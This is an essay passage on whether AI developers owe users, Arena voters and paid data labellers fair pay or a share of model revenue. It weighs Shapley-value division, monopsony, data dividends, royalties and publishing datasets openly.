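The defence of unpaid feedback is strong for an individual user. Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes perhaps two seconds, which is worth less than a cent at $15 an hour, and removing one person's rating from the training data would have no measurable effect. A tenant who gets useful advice and recovers an $800 deposit gains far more than the rating was worth.

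Even added together, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are worth less than one might expect. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users rated one answer a week, and each rating were worth $0.30, the lowest outside estimate for a paid comparison, the total would be $78 million a year, or about 16 cents per user. That figure is generous, because a thumbs rating gives less information than a comparison.

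Arena's voters do more work. Reading two answers properly might take a minute, worth 25 cents at the same wage. Sacra counts 82 million votes by June 2026, compared with the three million or so that Arena had reported in May 2025. Dividing a year's revenue at June's rate by the 79 million votes in between gives about $1.27 a vote. That is too high, because revenue was much lower for most of that time. But the jump in votes is so large that Sacra may be including ratings other than the original head-to-head votes, and with fewer votes the revenue per vote would be higher. Arena also has to pay its staff and run the site out of this revenue, so the difference between 25 cents and $1.27 isn't profit. Dividing the valuation by the votes gives about $38 each, but investors are paying for votes and customers that Arena doesn't have yet.

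For some users, though, the loss of privacy matters more than the time spent rating. A rated chat may contain medical records, debts or a confession, and the company may store it for three or five years. A user who rates a recipe gives up almost no privacy, while one who rates advice about a divorce gives up much more, and both receive the same service. Paying users for their time would not make up for a leak, so even if every rating earned a fair wage, companies would still have reason to ask for permission when users press the button and to store less of the conversation.

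#### Volunteers who voted for a ranking

Arena's visitors also use good models for free, and the site's 2024 terms disclosed that it could publish their data. They also came to vote, so most of the defence is stronger for them than for ChatGPT's users.

Arena's early voters could complain that its purpose has changed. In 2023 they were helping a university project rank models, and that project is now a company worth $3.1 billion that sells analysis of visitors' judgments. Arena can reply that the ranking is still free to read, that a university could hardly have paid for a site with tens of millions of visitors a month, and that new visitors know they are dealing with a company. This is a fair answer to people who vote today, but it is less convincing for the early voters, who gave their time partly because nobody was selling the result. They have a better claim to having the data kept open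 than to receiving 25 cents.

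## Whether contributors are owed a share of what models earn

If vendors paid labellers for every hour and developers asked before storing a rated chat, the developers would still keep the revenue. Some people think this is unfair in itself, because contributors helped to make what the developers sell. Their complaint differs from the charge of exploitation, which is about the terms of a bargain. On this view, a labeller with a decent wage and honest terms could still have a claim to part of the income. The argument runs as follows:

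1. What a developer earns from a model depends on people's judgments.
2. People who add value to a product deserve a share of its earnings in proportion to what they add.
3. Somebody can measure that share.
4. Wages or free use of the product have not already paid it.

So developers owe contributors a share of what their models earn.

Most people who argue that contributors are owed a share have writers in mind, not labellers. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to put half the shares of large AI companies into a public fund states that AI "derives its economic value from humanity's collective intelligence", according to The Next Web (2026), and lists books, songs, journalism and code. Labellers' claim to a share should be assessed separately, because they made their judgments on purpose, for a buyer and for a fee.

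### Joint production

Earnings depend partly on the judgments. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and few people would pay for a chat model that continues the text of a question instead of answering it. But earnings also depend on the pre-training text, the computers and the engineers.

Suppose a chat model earns $100 a day. Without the human judgments, the developer could still earn $40 a day from a clumsier model. Without the training text, the computers or the engineers, it would have nothing to sell. If each group claimed what the developer would lose without it, the people who judged answers would claim $60 a day, and the writers of the text, the computer suppliers and the engineers would claim $100 each. The claims would total $360 a day, but the model earns only $100.

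The Shapley value, which averages what each group adds over every order of joining, avoids this by giving the judges $15 and the other groups $28.33 each. But the result depends on the grouping. If hardware engineers and software engineers count as two groups, and the developer needs both, the judges' share falls to $12 even though nobody has worked any less. The result also depends on what substitutes exist. If AI feedback could produce a model that earned $90 without human judgments, the judges would get $2.50 under the original grouping.

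Joint production doesn't show that the judges' share is zero, because the engineers' work is just as hard to separate from everyone else's, and they receive salaries and often stock. But it does make any percentage partly a convention, and people who want a larger one can get it by choosing how to group the contributors.

### Who carries the risk

A developer's investors can reply that they put up money they may lose, while a labeller gets the fee whether or not anybody buys the model. If one labeller takes $25 and another takes $15 now plus $20 if the model succeeds, which has a 50% chance of happening, both can expect $25 on average. If the model does succeed, the second labeller ends up with $35, but the first has little basis for demanding the extra $10, since she was never at risk of getting only $15.

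If labellers had chosen a flat fee over a royalty, that would settle the matter, but platforms usually offer only the fee. Labellers also bear risks, such as unpaid preparation and sudden account closure. The risk investors take explains why they should get some return, but not why they should get all of it. Labellers who accepted a royalty would share that risk, because the royalty would pay nothing if the model earned nothing.

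A more basic problem with the principle that adding value earns a share is that it would also give a labeller's schoolteachers a claim. Kandpal and Raffel, who want developers to pay for pre-training text, give another counterexample. An engineer reads a blog post about a programming language, makes her company's software much faster, and gets a promotion. Nobody thinks she owes the blogger part of her raise. The example fits judgments less well than web text, because the blogger published for anyone to learn from, while a labeller works for a particular training set. But the labeller, unlike the blogger, was paid a fee for the work.

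RadicalxChange, a group that campaigns for new forms of shared ownership, has a narrower and better basis for the claim. Its *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) argues that the price of data reflects bargaining power instead of value, because a few rich buyers face millions of people who can't negotiate together. On this account, contributors deserve what they would have got in a fairer negotiation, which might be a share of revenue or just a higher fee. This argument doesn't need a universal rule about value, and it explains why a Tagalog speaker paid $7.50 an hour has a stronger complaint than a dermatologist paid $250.

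### The labeller nobody would miss

The made-up developer pays 100 labellers $25 each. The last one hired adds $25.02 in value, and no test would detect her absence, so her fee seems to have paid her for all but two cents of what she contributed.

But any of the hundred could have been the last, and together they bring in $27,273. Suppose a stalled bus needs 80 people to move it and 100 people push. The bus would still move if any one of them stopped, so each has a marginal value of zero. If the owner had promised the pushers a $100 reward, the obvious answer would be to pay them a dollar each, and it would be absurd to keep the money on the ground that no single pusher was needed.

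A marginal value near zero is a poor reason to deny the group a share, but a better reason to doubt that anyone can divide that share by individual merit. In *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, Vincent and Hecht (2023) simulated such a division on small artificial datasets, using a variant of the Shapley value that lets the user choose how much weight to give small or large groups. The most valuable item was worth 7.34 points of accuracy when they emphasised what an item adds to a small group, and the top value was 0.7 when they emphasised large groups. Both choices are defensible, and they would lead to very different payments.

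Vincent and Hecht recommend valuing groups instead of individuals. If contributors form ten *data coalitions*, each of which offers or withholds its members' data as a block, a developer can find every coalition's leave-one-out value with about ten extra training runs, or its exact Shapley value with 1,024 runs. Their simulations used a very simple classifier, and even ten training runs of a large chat model would be expensive, but valuing ten coalitions is a much smaller task than valuing a million comparisons.

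Some people want to price whole kinds of data without extra training runs. In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, Weyl and Castro Fernandez address the objection that valuing each item would cost most of what it is worth. As RadicalxChange describes their method, the measured relationship between data and performance would set the total payment, which would be divided according to the proportions in which a developer mixes its data sources. A weakness is that developers choose the mixture partly by price, so a source could earn a large share because it was cheap.

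Contributions are easier to measure when a system uses its sources openly. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes Parallel, a start-up building a search engine for AI agents, which pays publishers and other sources according to their estimated Shapley value when agents use their work. The agent's sources are on record, whereas a human preference comparison leaves only a tiny change spread across a model's parameters.

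### A price agreed in advance

A plumber who fixes a restaurant's pipes for a set fee has no claim on its revenue if the restaurant later becomes famous. The best objection to giving labellers a share of what models earn is that they also agree to a rate before they start. If a platform hid some of the terms, it owes them pay for the hidden hours, but that is separate from a share of the model's earnings.

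Labellers can reply that a comparison is more like a recording than a repair, because a developer can train on it again and a vendor can sometimes sell it several times. Film actors often get paid again when a film is repeated because their unions negotiated for it, while many session musicians take a single fee. Both groups work at an agreed price. Labellers have usually had no chance to bargain for repeat payments, which is a better argument for giving them that chance in future than for saying they are owed money for past work.

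Users have not agreed to a price for their data, and the free service is hard to count as payment when people who refuse training get the same service. Meta has come close to naming a price for business customers. Tunguz, an investor, calculates on his blog that Meta's discount for customers who let it use their data comes to $1.24 per million tokens. At that rate, a 2,000-token chat is worth about a quarter of a cent, and a person who had a thousand such chats in a year would get $2.48. Part of the discount may be meant to win customers, so the data could be worth less to Meta.

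### The doctor who trains her substitute

Suppose a doctor compares medical answers for 100 hours at $180 an hour, the top rate Outlier has advertised to doctors, and earns $18,000. The model improves until patients consult it instead of her, and her practice takes in $20,000 less every year. She feels the developer owes her more than her fee.

A colleague who never labelled anything loses the same $20,000. If the developer owes compensation for lost income, it owes him as much as her, but if it owes pay for work, only she has a claim, and the amount depends on her 100 hours of labelling, not on how much income she lost. She would also have lost almost as much if she had refused the job, because another doctor would have taken it. The lost income therefore can't be an unpaid part of her wage.

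A doctor's fee for labelling probably doesn't cover the loss the model causes her profession, even if she saw it coming. Say 1,000 doctors do the labelling, and the model costs 100,000 doctors $1,000 a year each. The total loss is $100 million a year, or $100,000 for each doctor who labelled. But one doctor's labelling accounts for only a thousandth of the loss, so it costs her $1 a year, and the rest falls on other doctors. She can therefore sensibly accept any fee that pays her properly for her time, even if it includes nothing for the damage to the profession.

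Patients gain much of what the doctors lose, though, through cheaper and quicker advice. A new clinic doesn't compensate the old one for the patients it attracts. The better reason to help displaced doctors is that people who lose their livelihood through no fault of their own need support, and that applies equally to the colleague. Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed government responses for unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. At the worst stage, these would include permanent support such as a universal basic income, which governments could provide without checking who had labelled data.

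Paying people for data may speed up their replacement by AI. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells two creators' work beside AI images trained on it. Creators who leave take their data with them. If the platform pays nothing for data, it must price the creators' work so that the weaker creator sells enough to stay. If it must share its AI revenue, her share is enough to keep her there, so the platform raises the price of human work and her sales fall to zero. The quality and price of the AI images are the same in both cases. Compensation leaves both creators with more money but consumers worse off.

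The result is purely theoretical, and the mechanism doesn't carry over directly to the doctor. She can't take back her old comparisons, so the developer has no reason to protect her practice, whether or not it pays her a share. But the model does separate two things she might want, money and the ability to keep seeing patients, and a royalty would provide only the money.

In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe, a research engineer, describes training models on the sort of data that a close friend and circe's own father produce. The friend, a mathematics student, set problems for a model on Outlier and corrected the first wrong step in its reasoning until it reached the right answer. The essay calls labelling "work that eats itself" because a model that has learned a skill can produce cheap examples of it. Instead of a share of revenue, circe asks for benefits such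 as a skills certificate that other platforms would accept, and information on which abilities a labeller's data helped to improve. These would cost little, and nobody would have to calculate a share. They would also help labellers find their next job, which a small royalty would not.

### Data as labour

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, favour treating user data at least partly as labour. They argue that companies treat it as capital gathered by watching willing people, and so neglect the part users play in creating it. In a shorter article for the Brookings Institution, *Should we treat data as labor? Let's open up the discussion*, the same group describes the present arrangement as an exchange of free services for data and asks whether it is the best one possible.

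Their economic argument is that the large platforms are *monopsonies*, buyers with so little competition that they can hold prices down by buying less. Suppose 100 people would sell their data for $1 each, and a total of 200 would sell for $2 each. Each person's data is worth $2.50 to the only buyer, which must pay everyone the same price. The buyer earns $150 if it buys from 100 people, but only $100 if it buys from all 200, because it must also pay the first 100 people $2. It therefore buys from 100 people at $1 each. Competing buyers would bid the price up to at least $2, and twice as many people would sell.

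Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues propose more competition, unions of data suppliers that could strike and certify quality, and rules that might include a minimum data wage. They accept that a minimum wage would need some thought when people enjoy the activity. Labour law protects people mainly because they bargain from a weak position, and many employees enjoy their jobs, so the case for protecting users could still hold even though rating an answer doesn't feel like work to most of them.

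Diminishing returns weaken a data strike. On the made-up developer's curve, a strike by 10 of the 100 labellers would cut the gain from 27.3 points to 27, or 1%, while a strike by 90 would cut it by 45%. Strikers could also withhold only new comparisons, since the developer would keep those it already had. A union of users would need an enormous membership to have a noticeable effect, while a union of tenancy lawyers might need only a few dozen members.

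Competition law is another obstacle, because independent sellers in the United States who agree on a price together risk breaking it. RadicalxChange wants a narrow exemption that would let groups of rights holders negotiate jointly with AI developers and go to binding arbitration if talks fail. It compares this to the 1922 act that lets farmers' cooperatives bargain together. Extending the exemption to self-employed labellers would help them, since union law does not currently cover them.

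A developer could also offer a share voluntarily. RadicalxChange describes an internal Anthropic memo from 2021, made public in a lawsuit, that proposed giving data producers equity in a model in proportion to their contributions. The memo's author is unknown, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed it in the margins. RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) explains that no company could afford to pay for data while its competitors trained on the same material for free. This explanation works well for web text but less well for comparisons, which developers already buy and mostly keep secret.

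### Dividing one per cent

A *data dividend* is a payment or other benefit that people receive afterward because their data helped train a system. Vincent and Hecht note two existing criticisms. The payments may be tiny and leave companies as powerful as before, and people who need money may give up more of their privacy to earn them.

A 1% dividend on OpenAI's reported run rate of $70 billion would be $700 million a year. The contractor count below is Mercor's figure for a typical week, and the other two counts are round numbers for a wide pool of freelancers and for all users.

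| Who gets the money | Number of people | Each person's share |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors active at one large vendor | 30,000 | About $23,000 |
| Everyone in a wide pool of freelancers | 900,000 | About $780 |
| All users | 1.2 billion | $0.58 |

Who counts as a contributor affects the size of each payment far more than the percentage does. Doubling the rate to 2% would double every payment, while paying contractors instead of users would multiply it by 40,000. The contribution argument doesn't settle who should count.

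Each row also has its own problem. Mercor's contractors earn an average of $133 a day, or about $49,000 over a full year, so $23,000 would raise their pay by nearly half. But they work for many developers, much of their work is no longer comparing answers, and people who left last year would get nothing. The pool of 900,000 would include people who signed up but never received a task. At 58 cents each, the cost of sending the money could exceed the payment.

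Dividing the fund by hours worked would be fairer than dividing it equally among people. If the 30,000 contractors each work 20 hours a week for 50 weeks, they work 30 million hours a year. Users who give five million thumbs ratings a week, at two seconds each, put in about 144,000 hours a year. Splitting the $700 million by hours would give contractors about $23 an hour and users about 1.3 cents a rating. All the users together would get $3.4 million, about half of one per cent of the fund. That money would be better spent on something they all use than sent to them individually.

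This division leaves out the people with the largest claim, those who wrote the pre-training text. If adding value earns a share, they must get one too, and Kandpal and Raffel estimate that replacing their work would cost far more than the rest of a model's training. Contributors who judged answers would then have to share the 1% with nearly everyone who has written on the web.

Several proposals avoid the problem by paying everyone. Schneier proposes an AI Dividend in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data*, modelled on Alaska's payments to its residents from oil revenue. Companies would pay a tiny fee for each word or pixel their models produce. Under Sanders's plan, described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the fund holding the companies' shares would pay Americans an annual dividend of 5%. Vincent has since suggested a tax that presumes a fixed part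 of an AI company's exceptional profit came from public data, with 50% as a starting point. OpenAI proposed its own public wealth fund in April, according to The Washington Times (2026).

These plans are simple to run because they don't try to measure anyone's contribution, but for the same reason they don't repay labellers for theirs. An American who has never used a chat model would get the dividend, while a labeller in Nairobi whose comparisons helped train one would not. Supporters can defend a public fund as a fair way to share a country's good fortune among its citizens, but that argument doesn't rely on the premises about contribution.

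### Royalties and small developers

Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties because few companies could afford to pay for all their training text up front. Contributors would get a percentage of a system's revenue as it came in. The total might be less than a rich company could pay at the start, but contributors would gain if the model became very profitable. The same scheme could cover labellers, on top of their hourly pay. But a developer might try to cut the hourly rate to offset the royalty, and labellers who need the money right away can't wait for a model to succeed.

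A royalty on revenue can take a large share of a small developer's profit. Suppose a start-up has $5 million in revenue and keeps 5% as profit. A 1% royalty would cost $50,000, a fifth of its $250,000 profit, while a large company with a 30% margin would lose only a thirtieth of its profit. If tracking and paying contributors cost another $100,000 a year, the start-up would have spent 3% of its revenue and have $100,000 of profit left. The same expense would be negligible for the large company. Separate royalties to writers, photographers and labellers would also add up. Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge critics' fear that compulsory payment would leave only the richest companies able to compete.

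A threshold removes most of the burden. Sanders's plan applies only to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. A royalty should apply only to revenue above that threshold. Otherwise, at a 1% rate, a company that grew from $199 million to $201 million would owe about $2 million instead of $10,000.

A developer that gives its model away would owe nothing if the charge were a percentage of revenue, but could owe a great deal if it were a fee per word. Under the plan in Raghavan's *The AI Dividend*, a company above the revenue threshold would owe the fee even for output it offers free, and would also pay for what its business customers produce with the model. If the same rule covered models that anyone can download, a large company would have to pay for words it cannot count, and might stop releasing such models.

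Paying annotators more could also benefit AI developers. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* describes a theoretical market in which very low prices drive away the best annotators and later make the models worse. It proposes pricing each item by its measured contribution, which again raises the difficulty of measuring that contribution. A developer could get some of the benefit more simply by paying more for the kinds of judgment that have improved its models before.

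### Giving the data back

Contributors can also get something back without payment if the developer or project publishes the comparisons for anyone to use. Kandpal and Raffel mention OpenAssistant Conversations, a public collection of chats and ratings by volunteers who agreed to help make a dataset. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, also open, contains comparisons by paid labellers, and companies may train commercial models on it. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to share this data, since it sells chips to the people who train models.

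Comparisons are well suited to publication because one developer can use them without leaving less for others. Suppose a dataset costs $2,500 to collect and is worth $2,000 to each of ten small developers. None of them would buy it alone, but together they would gain $20,000 from it. If a public body or charity paid for the dataset and published it, the benefit would be eight times the cost, and nobody would have to measure contributors' shares or collect royalties. Open data also lets outsiders check whose judgments a model learned from.

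Companies that already have the computers and customers to exploit a free dataset may gain the most from it. A licence could require anyone who trains on the data to publish the resulting model, but large developers would probably then avoid the data. A published dataset becomes less valuable as models change, so somebody has to keep paying for new comparisons. Publishing conversations can also expose private matters, so it is a poor way to repay users for rated chats.

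Open data is a suitable return for people who volunteered to build something public, including Arena's early voters. A company that publishes comparisons made by paid labellers still owes them the full wage, because they did the work for income. Publication may even reduce demand for their future work, as other developers train on the free comparisons instead of buying their own.
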